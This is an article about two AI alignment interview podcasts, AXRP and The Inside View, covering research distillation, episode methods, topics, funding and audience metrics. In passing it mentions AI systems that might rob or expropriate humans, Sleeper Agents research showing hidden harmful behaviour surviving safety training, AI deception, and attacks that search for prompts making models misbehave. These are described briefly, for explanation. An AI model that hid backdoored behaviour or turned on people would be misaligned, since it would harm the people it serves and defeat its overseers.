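# Technical interview podcasts with AI alignment researchers

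## What a technical research interview is and what it is meant to do

A handful of podcasts interview AI alignment researchers at length about their work. Alignment research is the study of how to get AI systems to do what people intend, including systems that may become more capable than the people overseeing them. Many alignment researchers worry that a powerful system with the wrong aims could cause a catastrophe. AXRP (the AI X-risk Research Podcast) and The Inside View stay closer to the research than most of these podcasts. AXRP covers one researcher and one body of work at a time, and The Inside View is a one-person video and audio show.

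Alignment research comes out in scattered places. Some of it goes on arXiv, an open server where researchers post papers, often before journal review. Much of it appears on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for people who work on alignment, or on LessWrong, the larger site connected to it. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish reports on their own websites. A post can rely on several earlier posts and on a term that another author uses differently, so an outsider has no obvious place to start.

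Poor writing is part of the trouble. In *Call For Distillers*, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, calls many of the field's technical researchers "bad-to-mediocre" at writing up their ideas so that others can follow. One of his own posts, on a mathematical definition of abstraction, came out about two months after he had the rough mathematics, because explaining it decently took that long. He still did not think the explanation was very good, and he had yet to write the post saying why the result was interesting. Adam Gleave, a researcher who helped run the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant fund of the effective altruism movement, similarly complained in the fund's *May 2021* grant report that "slippery and imprecise language" is common in AI safety and often leads to confusion.

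### Research debt and distillation

Olah and Carter (2017) named the general problem in the machine learning article *Research Debt*. They adapted the term from technical debt, which programmers build up when they write code quickly and have to fix it later. Research debt builds up when people publish ideas without ever explaining them properly. Either the person explaining an idea or the person trying to understand it has to put in effort, which Olah and Carter call interpretive labour. If the author does little of it, every reader has to do more.

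Suppose each researcher in a group of N spends *a* hours explaining their own idea and *b* hours understanding each colleague's. Each person then spends roughly *a* + *b*N hours in total. If explaining takes ten hours and understanding takes two, explaining is a noticeable share of the total in a group of 20. In a group of 200, each person needs about 400 hours to keep up with everyone else. If everyone spent ten more hours explaining and this halved the readers' time, each person would save nearly 200 hours. When researchers in a growing field don't spend that extra time, they specialise to limit how much they have to understand, and the field splits into groups that no longer read each other's work.

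Distillation is Olah and Carter's word for clearing research debt by re-explaining existing research so that others can understand it faster, without adding new results. A good explanation often transforms the idea, and they think this can take as much effort and understanding as the discovery did, so researchers cannot just hand the job to people who know less.

Few people distil research. Olah and Carter's experience was that good researchers do not find it worthwhile to take time away from new results, and they mostly rejected the cynical explanation that researchers like their work to look difficult. Plenty of other people would like to distil, but they have no career path, few places to learn and few role models, because their colleagues do not regard distillation as a real research contribution.

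The essay appeared in Distill, an online machine-learning journal founded to fix this problem. Its founders thought that if a journal published explanations and interactive articles, authors could claim academic credit for them and more people would write them. When Distill (2021) suspended publication, its editors said they no longer believed this. Open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and conservative ones did not change their position. The effort involved held authors back, as did the shortage of people with both scientific and design skills. The volunteer editors often spent 50 hours or more on an early article, and several burned out. The hiatus became indefinite. *Distilling Research at Scale* (Oderinwale, 2025) still described explanations as falling further behind the volume of new research.

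The incentives in alignment look much the same. Gleave thought distillation was "under-incentivized" by both universities and the big AI companies, though he was unsure whether AI safety, a small field in 2021, needed much of it. He expected the need to grow with the field, as the *b*N term implies.

Wentworth's post was a recruiting call for two jobs. An independent distiller takes published research and writes up the intuition behind it, with new examples and an account of what the result is for. Wentworth's example was Rob Miles, who makes explanatory YouTube videos. An adjunct distiller works directly with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up their thinking, as Mark Xu had done for the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. Wentworth suggested that anyone hoping to become an adjunct do a trial run by interviewing a researcher about part of their work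 and then distilling the conversation.

### The interview as a form

A technical research interview is a recorded long conversation, usually one to three hours, in which a researcher explains their own papers or research agenda to an informed host. (A research agenda is a connected set of questions and methods that a person or group pursues.)

In a good research interview, the host has read the paper, can stop the guest when a step is missing, and isn't arguing an opposing case. Filan, who hosts AXRP, describes the aim as getting a sense of why the guests wrote their work and how it might reduce the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe. In a talk, by contrast, the speaker fixes the order, and a listener who gets lost early usually stays lost until the questions at the end. A news reporter asks on behalf of people who will never read the paper, and may keep only two sentences of the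 answer. Debaters have positions to defend, so admitting a weak point hurts their case.

A technical research interview needs more than length and an informed host. Filan later started a second show, which AXRP's *New podcast The Filan Cabinet* (2022) introduced as conversations with anyone he liked about anything he liked. Its first episode was a long interview with Carrick Flynn about his campaign for a seat in Congress, with no research to explain. AXRP itself has an episode on AI journalism, so the definition fits episodes better than whole shows.

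Research interviews are secondary resources, which summarise, discuss or teach research done elsewhere, as newsletters, courses and videos do. Whether an interview is also a distillation depends on the host. In Olah and Carter's terms, an interview takes little effort on the explaining side, at least for the guest, who gives up an afternoon where a Distill article could take weeks. It is less certain that interviews save the audience effort. A listener spends one to three hours on a conversation that wanders, while a well-made article on the same result might take twenty minutes to read. Interviews make most sense where the realistic alternative is no explanation at all.

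The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, ran a predecessor to AXRP and The Inside View called the AI Alignment Podcast from 2018 to 2020, and lists 29 episodes of it. The series treated alignment as an interdisciplinary subject, with episodes on metaethics, moral uncertainty and cyber security as well as technical ones on inverse reinforcement learning (inferring what someone wants from how they behave). It also included a two-part overview of technical alignment with the researcher Rohin Shah, who was later one of the first three guests on AXRP when Filan launched it at the end of 2020. According to *Announcing AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast*, the plan was to interview a researcher about a paper and why its ideas matter. The institute's main podcast continues, now weekly under the host Gus Docker, and covers biotechnology and other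 global risks as well as AI. The 80,000 Hours Podcast, from a careers charity, also interviews alignment researchers among guests on many other subjects. AXRP and The Inside View spend more of their running time than these shows on the details of particular pieces of alignment work.

### What a conversation could add to a paper

People usually justify these interviews by claiming that researchers reveal things in conversation that their papers leave out. Asya Bergal, who chaired the Long-Term Future Fund, explained a small grant to AXRP by arguing that informal conversation can show the motives behind a piece of research, and how confident the researcher is in each conclusion, better than published work does. Bergal also reported understanding some research better from talks than from the papers, such as a talk by the physicist Jared Kaplan on how language models improve with scale. The evidence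 was Bergal's own experience and a report that at least one AXRP listener had felt the same. That was enough to justify a grant of a few thousand dollars, but it does not settle whether conversation conveys these things better than papers do.

A third possible gain is hearing about failed attempts, since papers tend to present the route that worked. Olah and Carter noticed that some people hold a much more developed version of an idea than the public one, often because the rest is not publishable in the traditional way. A host who asks "what did you try first?" might get some of it on the record. A host can also ask follow-up questions, which a reader of a paper cannot. If Gleave is right about slippery language, asking what exactly a guest means by "goal" or "agent" could be useful even when the answer is muddled, because it exposes the confusion.

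Each of these is a hypothesis and could be wrong. The motive may already be in the paper's introduction. Guests can give neater reasons in hindsight, and people often sound surer aloud than in writing, or less sure out of politeness. A friendly host may let a vague answer pass. To test these hypotheses, one can compare a transcript with the papers it discusses, find what appears only in the transcript, and ask whether any of it would change how a reader understands or uses the result.

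A commenter under Wentworth's post wondered when language models would be able to distil research. By 2026, a newcomer can question a chatbot about a paper for as long as they like, which provides a good part of what an independent distiller used to offer and arguably some of what an interview offers. But a chatbot has no access to what the researcher never wrote down, so the case for interviews now depends more on learning about motives, doubts and dead ends than on explanation.

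### Downloads, plays and views

Claims about who listens to these shows rest on three counts, and each records a different event.

A download means that a device fetched the file. Under the industry's main standard, kept by the advertising standards body IAB Tech Lab, the device must have fetched enough to play for one minute, and repeat requests from the same internet address and app within about a day count once. IAB Tech Lab's *Podcast Measurement Technical Guidelines* (2024) note that server logs look the same whether someone is listening or saving the episode for later. Cridland, in *How to understand podcast stats*, estimates that about 13% of downloads go unplayed. He bases this on a bug that stopped some versions of Apple's podcast app from downloading episodes automatically in the summer of 2021. Most listeners did not notice, since pressing play still fetched the file, but one measurement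 firm recorded 31% fewer Apple downloads. Apple accounts for about 40% of all podcast downloads, so the drop equaled a little over 12% of the total. Cridland admits that summer may be unrepresentative and that Apple has since changed how its app behaves.

Counting devices is also different from counting people. Thirty colleagues with iPhones on one office network can register as a single listener, and one person who uses a laptop at home, a phone on the train and a desktop at work can register as three. The phrase "within a day" can also be defined in more than one way. PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab forces video podcasts under the same download counting rules* (2026) describes a worked example from a July 2026 draft of the standard, in which one device requests an episode four times between Monday and Wednesday. Two of the permitted definitions of a day give three downloads, though not the same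 three, and another gives two.

A play means that someone pressed play and, usually, continued past a minimum time, which varies by company. Since June 2026, a play on Spotify has required thirty seconds of listening or watching, according to Spotify's *Introducing a New Standard for Podcast Plays and Upgraded Creator Analytics Experience*. An older rule, in Spotify's *How we count plays, starts, and streams*, required sixty seconds or a download, so play counts from different years may not match. Apple counts anything over zero seconds and can count one person many times. Podnews' *Spotify redefines a “play”* reports that its own weekly show had 2,093 downloads to Apple's app and 3,200 Apple plays in May 2026.

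Since 24 August 2026, YouTube has counted a view as soon as a video's first frame plays, even if the video started automatically because someone's cursor rested on the thumbnail (YouTube, 2026). The older measure, which required a click or some seconds of watching, is now called an "engaged view". The public view count of an interview uploaded in 2022 therefore mixes the two measures.

Adding the three counts together gives a meaningless number, because one listener can appear in all of them. Someone's app might download an episode automatically before they start it on Spotify and then open the YouTube version to see a diagram. Another listener might download a dozen episodes and play none of them. The thresholds are also very short compared with the recordings, since thirty seconds is 0.4% of a two-hour interview. Apple's *Analytics* guide defines an "engaged listener" more strictly, as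 someone who heard at least 20 minutes or 40% of an episode, but Apple reports that figure only to the people who run the show, and only for its own app. An outsider comparing two interview podcasts usually has only the public view counts and whatever download figures the hosts have disclosed.

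## AXRP: one researcher and one body of work at a time

Daniel Filan launched AXRP in December 2020, when he was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an alignment research group at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI's *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021) mentions that the first three guests, Adam Gleave, Rohin Shah and Andrew Critch, were all CHAI researchers. Six months later, CHAI's *Two New AXRP Episodes* (2021) announced episode 8, with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a former CHAI student who had become a professor at MIT.

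The show reached episode 50 in August 2026 but has 59 interviews, because Filan numbered one early conversation 7.5 and nine shorter ones 38.0 to 38.8. Filan has interviewed 57 people. Beth Barnes, Evan Hubinger, Vanessa Kosoy and Caspar Oesterheld have each appeared twice.

For the first three years, Filan released about nine interviews a year. He released 16 in 2024 and 12 in 2025, but only four in the first eight months of 2026. There were two recent gaps of about five months each, from August 2025 to January 2026 and from February to August 2026, and episode 51 had not appeared by early September. Filan has mostly made the show alongside his studies or his job, so its pace depends on how much spare time he has.

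Episode 50 was an interview with Eli Lifland about *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2025. In the scenario, AI systems overtake the best human programmers in 2027, and then the story splits into two endings. By the time the interview came out, the group had moved on to a newer scenario, *AI 2040*, and Filan joked in his notes that the episode had arrived "at long last". The delay let him ask Lifland how people had received *AI 2027* and what Lifland now thought about takeoff, meaning how fast AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. About six minutes of the interview cover how to start working in AI forecasting.

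### How an episode is made

An episode starts with a piece of work. Filan still describes the show as conversations with researchers "about their papers", but he has also based episodes on a blog post and on Google DeepMind's 2025 paper setting out its whole approach to safety. His 2021 interview with Katja Grace covered a survey of AI experts on when machines would outperform people, as well as the other work of AI Impacts, the project she ran.

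Filan then reads the work and makes notes. Patreon subscribers who pay $5 a month can see pictures of these notes and of the ones he makes while the guest is talking, according to AXRP's *New Patreon tiers + MATS applications* (2024). In a February 2026 interview, he told the guest that he had tried to read the latest version of a post because he knew it had changed since publication.

Episodes open in a fixed way. In his 2021 interview with Grace, Filan introduces the guest, names the paper and its co-authors, and tells listeners where to find the links and the transcript. The opening had barely changed by 2026, apart from a request for patrons and feedback. Episode length varies a good deal. The median item on Filan's feed is an hour and 47 minutes long, and the longest recent one, with the law professor Peter Salib, is three hours and 21 minutes.

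Filan pays other people to do much of the audio editing and transcription. Finan Adamson edited the audio for the first year or so. Jack Garrett, who also wrote the theme music, took over in March 2022, and Kate Brunotts has been the editor since October 2024. Amber Dawn Ace has helped with transcription since August 2022.

AXRP's transcripts are probably its most useful product for anyone doing research. They are published in full on its site, with a timestamp on each turn, a heading for each topic, and square brackets around words edited for clarity. The episode notes list the topics with timestamps and link to the research discussed, so a reader can go straight to the relevant part. Reading is also faster than listening. LessWrong's *AXRP* page gives an estimated reading time of 89 minutes for the 2025 interview with Jason Gross on compact proofs (short mathematical proofs about how well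 a neural network performs), while the recording lasts two hours and 36 minutes.

Guests can correct their answers after an interview. Oesterheld's second interview, in February 2026, was about program equilibrium, a branch of game theory in which the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. He later decided that he had wrongly answered a question Filan asked two hours in. The episode notes now include a correction, timestamped to the second, that explains what would really happen. The audio still contains the wrong answer, so listeners who don't read the notes will miss the correction.

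Filan also posts transcripts to the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, where people who already read alignment research will come across them. The transcripts rarely start a discussion there, and 11 of the 15 episodes on the Alignment Forum's *AXRP* page have no comments. Readers may have little to add to a transcript that already contains the objections, or they may not have finished it.

### What Filan asks

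The February 2026 episode with Guive Assadi illustrates the method well because the argument needs no mathematics. Assadi writes a blog and is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He argued in a post that giving AIs property rights would make them less likely to rob or kill people.

Before raising any criticism, Filan asks Assadi for a quick overview and then for a description of the proposed world, including which AIs would have rights and what those rights would be. Assadi says present systems would not qualify. AIs with fairly consistent goals across different situations would be able to earn wages, refuse work, make contracts, and own things such as land and shares. Filan had interviewed Salib about a similar idea eight months earlier, so he asks how the two differ. Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein expect AIs to want human labour,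 for example to maintain data centres. Assadi does not assume this, and thinks people could live off what they own without producing anything.

Next Filan restates the argument in his own words and asks "Is that a fair summary?" He waits for Assadi to agree before asking for the reasons. Assadi answers with an analogy to Alaska, where all the property is worth something like a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could in principle amend the constitution and take it. One reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder whether they were next, and would work and invest less. Assadi argues that AIs that had come to rely on the property system would have the same reason to leave human property alone.

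Filan objects that the analogy depends on the parties being in similar positions. He is in much the same position as an Alaskan, but a very capable AI is not in the same position as a person who produces nothing. AIs could agree to expropriate only those who contribute nothing, and any AI still doing useful work would be safe.

Assadi replies that no AI stays useful forever. Suppose there are three grades of AI and the weakest still does some work. Better systems will eventually replace it, and it will then have savings but contribute nothing, like the humans before it. An AI that foresees this has a reason to oppose any rule that lets the useful take from the useless. Filan then notes that this reply assumes AI progress will continue after humans become obsolete and older systems will fear being left behind. They would have no such fear if they could upgrade themselves. Assadi asks why people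 couldn't be upgraded too, and Filan answers that engineers can log an AI's training data and inspect all its artificial neurons, which is much harder with a brain.

In under half an hour, then, a listener hears the claim, the strongest worry about it and the assumption the reply depends on. Some of what Assadi says goes beyond what he had written. He explains that he cut a sentence calling property rights the best way to reduce the risk of a violent uprising, because the post never argued for it, but says he still believes it. He also suggests on the spot that AIs might want to retire, and warns that he doesn't want to base any argument on it. Both remarks show how confident he is in an idea, which Asya Bergal, of the Long-Term Future Fund, thought conversation could bring out.

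The approach also has weaknesses. When the two discuss whether people could fight back hard enough to deter robbery, Filan points out that AIs might have much better security. Assadi calls the question complicated and somewhat separate, and the conversation moves on. An opponent in a debate would have pressed the point, because the answer affects how much the rest of the argument has to establish.

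Filan's questions about how a field works tend to produce material that papers usually leave out. With Salib he spent more than 17 minutes on how law reviews and AI conferences operate, which, according to his notes, he found hard to believe. In the interview with David Rein about measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, he digressed for six minutes to discuss *Inventing Temperature*, a book on how scientists came to measure temperature. The notes for several episodes, including the 2025 interview with Owain Evans, have an entry on how other people received the work.

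### Which agendas got time

Sorted by main subject, the 59 interviews divide as follows. Episode 25 came out in 2023 and episode 26 in November of that year.

| Main subject | Episodes 1–25 | Episodes 26–50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences, oversight and reliable training | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Interpretability and how networks learn | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Law, governance, security and society | 0 | 10 | 10 |
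| Theory of agents and their goals | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Forecasting AI progress | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tests and experiments on the behaviour of existing models | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Cooperation and game theory | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Overviews of the whole problem | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **26** | **33** | **59** |

The boundaries between topics are rough. Mark Xu's method for noticing when a network gets its answer in an unusual way counts here as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network), but it is also meant for oversight. Moving a few episodes like that one to another topic wouldn't change the overall pattern.

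Early episodes were mostly about how to specify what people want and how to reason about agents in the abstract. Filan gave two episodes to Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent should reason when no hypothesis it can consider is exactly right, and two to debate, in which AIs argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. He also interviewed Scott Garrabrant on finite factored sets, a mathematical treatment of time and causation, and John Wentworth on natural abstractions. Of the seven episodes on the theory of agents, only the one with Jan Kulveit came out after 2023.

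Episodes on law and governance replaced many of the theory episodes. The first interview on AI governance was with Elizabeth Seger in November 2023. Five months later, Gabriel Weil discussed suing AI companies over the risks they create. Later guests talked about journalism, AI-assisted coups and, in Salib's and Assadi's episodes, rights for AIs. Five of the seven interviews from episode 44 onwards are on law, governance or forecasting. The technical episodes also became more practical, as Filan now interviewed people who run experiments on existing language models. Interpretability went from three episodes to eight, including two on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn.

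The change may reflect a shift in the field, since after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers had capable models to test and governments had begun to consider AI laws. It may also reflect a shift in Filan's interests and contacts. An episode list isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Some subjects hardly appear. Judging by the titles, no episode is mainly about AI welfare, export controls on chips, or treaties between governments. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, got one dedicated episode, in which Scott Emmons discussed its problems. The back catalogue therefore covers alignment in detail but unevenly.

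### Money and audience

The Long-Term Future Fund's first grant to AXRP, in April 2021, was $5,280 for audio editing, transcription and recording space. It was the third smallest of the 27 grants in that round, which totaled about $1.65 million. The fund paid for the show because Bergal had listened to or read several episodes, thought the questions were good, and knew of people who had got something out of them. Filan had reported 200 to 400 downloads per episode as of early March. Bergal found a guide that put such numbers in the top 10% to 25% of podcasts, but she called this a "pretty dubious" measure and thought it was too early to know how the show would do.

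Between January 2022 and April 2023, the fund made a larger grant of $23,544 for 12 more episodes, or $1,962 each, which also paid Filan for his own time (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*). Bergal repeated the reasons from 2021 almost word for word. Bergal was already strongly inclined to fund the show, so didn't look closely at the survey data Filan had sent on how people rated AXRP against other alignment resources. The fund therefore renewed its support at more than four times the price without relying on new measurements.

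The same report contains more specific evidence from Oliver Habryka, another fund manager, who was assessing a separate grant to Kosoy. He had found nobody who could explain Kosoy's work fairly simply, but had since heard that the AXRP interview was a better introduction than earlier material. This is hearsay about one episode, but it is the kind of result a distillation should produce, on a subject where beginners have few other options. Habryka's *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, a call for applications to a new funding programme, lists the $23,544 for AXRP among examples of particularly good grants.

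Lightspeed Grants then supported the show itself. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $2,200 for the "Filan AI Risk Podcast" from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds much of this field. The Long-Term Future Fund is no longer an option, as a new Transformative AI Fund has replaced it (EA Funds, *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*).

Filan opened a Patreon account for listeners' contributions and a merchandise shop in early 2023. AXRP's *Store, Patreon, Video* (2023) announced both, along with an illustrated clip of Kosoy explaining one principle of infra-Bayesian physicalism. The shop sold hoodies, stickers and, for a time, jigsaw puzzles, but closed within five months. The interviews remain free. In June 2023 AXRP (2023) told potential patrons that $50 a month bought a "currently very high" chance of a thank-you by name, so few people can have been paying that much.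 The same notice invited listeners to fill in a short survey about their careers, which was smaller than the survey of alignment resources Filan had run in 2022.

AXRP's *supporting the podcast* page says that these payments also help Filan and his funders judge whether people value the show, and that the audience is small enough for one listener's feedback to be informative. Figures from individual apps are consistent with a small audience. In early 2026, Filan's page on Castbox, one of the smaller podcast apps, showed 82 subscribers and 1,733 plays across 60 items, or about 29 plays each. Apple's listing had nine ratings. Neither app's figures give the total audience, and the 2021 download figures predate most of the episodes.

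### The host's ties to his guests

Filan has worked in the field he covers for as long as the show has run. He finished his doctorate in 2024 and was a senior research manager at MATS, a training programme in which alignment researchers mentor newcomers. He then did risk assessment at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR's *Daniel Filan* page listed him as technical staff in early 2026, and METR now lists him as a former employee.

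These jobs help with the interviews, because Filan works around alignment research, knows which assumptions other researchers would dispute, and can reach guests without a press office. They also create conflicts of interest. In episode 47, in January 2026, he interviewed Rein, a METR researcher, about METR's best-known measurement. Barnes, who founded METR, had already been on twice. The topic list for Rein's episode includes sceptical subjects, such as why the tasks are mostly software engineering and how realistic they are. But the list doesn't show how hard Filan pressed, so listeners have reason to check that transcript more carefully than the one with Assadi.

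Several people involved in the grants have also been guests on AXRP. Gleave, the show's first guest, was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021, and both he and Habryka stayed out of the vote and final discussion on Filan's application. Hubinger, the guest of episode 4, was a temporary manager in that round, and the recusal note doesn't name him. Lifland, the guest of episode 50, wrote the fund's later report on its grants from May 2023 to March 2024 with Zhang, Parikh and colleagues. None of this suggests that anyone acted improperly, but the people who judged the show worth paying for were often its guests or their colleagues, and they may value a detailed conversation about alignment more than an outsider would.

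The MATS connection matters most to newcomers. In September 2024 Filan announced on the feed that applications were open and named five past guests whom applicants could work with, including Hubinger, Emmons and Stephen Casper. He disclosed that he worked for MATS and was "not totally neutral", but said the programme wasn't paying him to advertise it. A listener could hear Casper explain an approach to interpretability for two hours and then apply to work on it with him. It is unknown how many listeners did so, and some would have applied anyway.

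## The Inside View: a one-person video and audio show

Michaël Trazzi himself did most of the work that Filan pays other people to do. He prepared the interviews for The Inside View, recorded them on video and audio, edited them, and put transcripts on the show's website. His first guest was Connor Leahy, who co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that released large language models for anyone to use. The audio feed reached 52 items, and the newest on Trazzi's Apple listing in June 2026 was still an interview with the alignment researcher Owain Evans from 23 August 2024.

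The show's name comes from forecasting, where taking the inside view means reasoning from the details of a case and taking the outside view means looking at how similar cases turned out. An inside view of when AI will be able to do a scientist's job might start from the mistakes current models make and how fast they are disappearing, while an outside view might start from how long earlier technologies took to replace skilled workers. Trazzi wanted "a place where people discuss their inside views about existential risk from AI".

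Trazzi usually started by asking guests what they expected to happen and why, whereas Filan starts from a piece of research. Trazzi's guests therefore didn't need to have written a paper, or even to think the risk was serious.

### Guests and questions

Several guests thought alignment researchers were worrying too much or about the wrong thing. Blake Richards, who studies brains and machine learning at McGill University, argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, is not a coherent concept. The philosopher Raphaël Millière argued against the idea that making models bigger is enough to reach AGI. Trazzi wrote in the episode notes that he disagreed with many of the assumptions of Breandan Considine, a doctoral student at McGill, but that he invited people with different inside views so that the AI community could talk to each other and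 coordinate better.

Trazzi often asked guests to put a number on the danger. Katja Grace gave a 7% chance that AI destroys the world. Curtis Huebner, then head of alignment at EleutherAI, put the probability of doom at 90%. These numbers quickly show where a guest stands, but they are only as useful as the reasons behind them. Huebner's episode has a chapter of about two minutes on the best counterarguments to his estimate, and spends about 14 minutes on how much computing power a dangerous model would need and why his figure might be wrong.

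Papers tended to come up later in the conversation than they do on AXRP. Collin Burns, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written a paper on finding out what a language model "knows" from its internal activity, without using any correct answers for training. His method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The paper comes up about 24 minutes into his interview, after discussion of the Rubik's Cube world record he set in 2015, what convinced him that alignment mattered, and whether AI could automate AI research within five years. Most of the next two hours is about the paper, its limitations, and related ideas.

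The difference between the shows is clearer in their interviews with Grace. Filan's 2021 interview was about her survey of AI experts. Trazzi began with her argument that people have neglected slowing AI down as a way to reduce the risk, and didn't reach her newer survey until 56 minutes in.

Trazzi introduced David Krueger, then an assistant professor at Cambridge, as famous there for not having a research agenda, because he preferred to let his seven doctoral students direct their own work. That would have made him an awkward guest for a show built around research agendas. He and Trazzi talked for more than 24 minutes about how to get academics to work on alignment, a discussion that is useful to a newcomer and unlikely to appear in a technical paper.

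Some of the conversations were closer to promotion. Leahy's second appearance lasted more than two hours and 40 minutes, almost an hour of which was about Conjecture, the alignment company he had recently started. The topics in Trazzi's notes include reasons to consider working there.

Both Filan, in episode 19, and Trazzi have interviewed Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind on mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering the computations inside a neural network). Trazzi asked about several of his papers, how he got into the field, how he does research and how a beginner should start. The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* opens with selected remarks, each linked to its place in the full transcript. In one, Nanda says it would be embarrassing if AI killed everyone and people could have interpreted it but hadn't tried hard enough.

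### A video a day

In July 2023 Trazzi tried to release a video every day but missed some. Many were short interviews about single papers at ICML, a large machine learning conference. Erik Jones, a Berkeley doctoral student, took less than 25 minutes to explain a method that automatically searches for prompts that make a language model misbehave. Trazzi also asked Nina Rimsky to explain AI deception on camera two days after meeting her at a party, because he had found her earlier explanation clear.

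The challenge also led him to publish old recordings. He had interviewed Aran Komatsuzaki, a lead researcher on one of EleutherAI's models, in June 2022 and had put off editing the recording until it seemed too old to publish. He released it a year later anyway. He had interviewed Considine a few months before the challenge. Considine talked for two hours, much longer than Trazzi had expected, and the camera ran out of battery. With Considine's consent, Trazzi replaced some of the missing footage with AI-generated video.

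Besides interviews, Trazzi made explainers, which are closer to distillation. One covered a post by the researcher Richard Ngo, who calls a system "t-AGI" if it can beat most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. For example, a one-minute AGI would beat most experts at most tasks when they have a minute for each, and a one-month AGI would do so when they have a month.

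### Plays and views

In the proposal he posted in early 2024 on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public, Trazzi reported that most episodes got 500 to 1,000 plays. He counted either a download or more than a minute of listening as a play. He also gave figures for three popular interviews:

| Guest | Audio plays | YouTube views | Views per play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joscha Bach | 3,000 | 35,000 | 12 |
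| Robert Miles | 1,300 | 35,000 | 27 |
| Connor Leahy | 1,200 | 16,000 | 13 |

Miles explains AI safety on his own YouTube channel. His interview had as many video views as Bach's, but only a few hundred more audio plays than a good ordinary episode. Most likely, YouTube users who already knew Miles came to watch him, while the audio audience was mostly the show's regular followers. Bach, a cognitive scientist with a wide public following, seems to have attracted new listeners as well as viewers, since his episode had three times the usual maximum number of plays.

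This is only an inference, because neither count shows why people watched or listened. YouTube also recommends videos to strangers, whereas podcast apps mostly deliver episodes to existing subscribers, so there would have been a gap even without a famous guest. Trazzi also did not report how many views his ordinary interviews got.

None of the three popular interviews was mainly about a paper. Trazzi and Bach talked for over three hours about nuclear weapons, climate change and the films *Barbie* and *Oppenheimer*, among other things. Miles spent nearly half an hour on making YouTube videos, and Leahy's interview opened with a review of AGI memes. The interviews with the biggest audiences therefore gave newcomers relatively little help with particular research.

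Trazzi had 16 supporters on Patreon, who together gave about $100 a month. Three of the 15 patrons he thanked in the notes to one 2023 episode had been guests on the show. The Castbox figures also suggest a small audience, even allowing for how few people use the app. *The Inside View* had 39 subscribers and 671 plays there, or about 13 plays per item, compared with about 29 for AXRP.

### Fifty-two videos for $40,000

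Trazzi proposed publishing a video explainer or podcast every week for a year, 52 in all, for $40,000 (about $769 each). The money would cover his salary and taxes and, if he raised the full amount, travel and some outside help. If donors gave less, he would make proportionally fewer videos, so half the money would fund 26.

He had published 49 explainers and podcasts in 2023, so a weekly video was plausible. But he had made five in the previous six weeks, a pace he calculated would give about 43 in a year. He also warned that he tended to underestimate how long a good video takes and had overcommitted his time.

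Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, gave a token amount to help the project reach its $500 minimum. Chen liked the guests and the production quality but admitted he had not listened much. He considered the YouTube view counts "low-ish" and did not know whether the videos had helped anyone, so he asked for more testimonials.

The most specific comment came from Cameron Holmes, a patron since the show began, who had come to alignment as an outsider. Holmes credited the show with an introduction to the field and its main ideas that went beyond Miles's videos, and thought it could do the same for others. Kunvar Thaman gave $500, had recommended many episodes to others and thought the show was especially useful early in an AI safety career. Thaman blamed the low view counts on marketing and suggested that Trazzi ask established podcasters for advice. Emil Wallner, a machine learning engineer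 and two-time guest, praised the show for making difficult ideas easy to follow. Another commenter, Dr Waku, called it a great project.

These comments show that some people learned from The Inside View, but they do little to resolve Chen's second doubt. Most of the commenters had paid for the show, appeared on it, or both. Only Holmes described a change in their own understanding, while Thaman's remark about early careers was an opinion about other people. Nobody mentioned taking up a research topic because of an episode.

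Trazzi's Manifund account shows gifts of $15,269 to the project. Of this, he gave $1,500 himself, and Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, gave $4,000 intended for a documentary. Other people gave the remaining $9,769 towards the videos, enough for about 13 at the price in the proposal.

By that standard, Trazzi delivered more than donors had paid for. His August 2024 report lists 23 videos from a run of daily uploads in May and June. Eight were paper walkthroughs, in which he explained a paper to the camera. One covered Anthropic's work on finding recognisable concepts inside a large model. Others covered *Sleeper Agents*, which found that a hidden harmful behaviour can survive safety training. He also made a series about talking to an AI therapist every day for a week. New interviews were scarcer. From March to August, the audio feed gained only two that he conducted himself, one with the podcaster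 Nathan Labenz and the one with Evans. (Two other researchers interviewed Ethan Perez for the April episode.)

Trazzi planned to fly to San Francisco in September to meet people who worked full-time on AI safety and record interviews. He never published another long interview on the feed. In mid-2025 he ended the project with a final report that read only "closing project".

### A film, then short clips

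That autumn Trazzi filmed a documentary about SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In *Finishing The SB-1047 Documentary*, Trazzi (2024) promised a one-hour film that would give both sides of the argument. He used some of the same interviewing skills, and the film included at least one of the show's earlier guests, Holly Elmore, who campaigns for pausing AI development.

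Trazzi writes in Manifund's *SB-1047 Documentary Post-mortem* that the film took 27 weeks and cost $157,000, instead of the planned six weeks and $55,000. At one stage, seven professionals worked on it full-time. He raised about $143,000, which left him about $14,000 short, roughly what he had budgeted to pay himself. The film came out in May 2025 and got 20,000 views on YouTube and 100,000 on X. For the same money, the 2024 proposal would have produced about 200 explainers and podcasts, and the interview with Miles already had more YouTube views than the film got. But Trazzi wanted the film to inform policymakers, and YouTube views don't measure whether it did.

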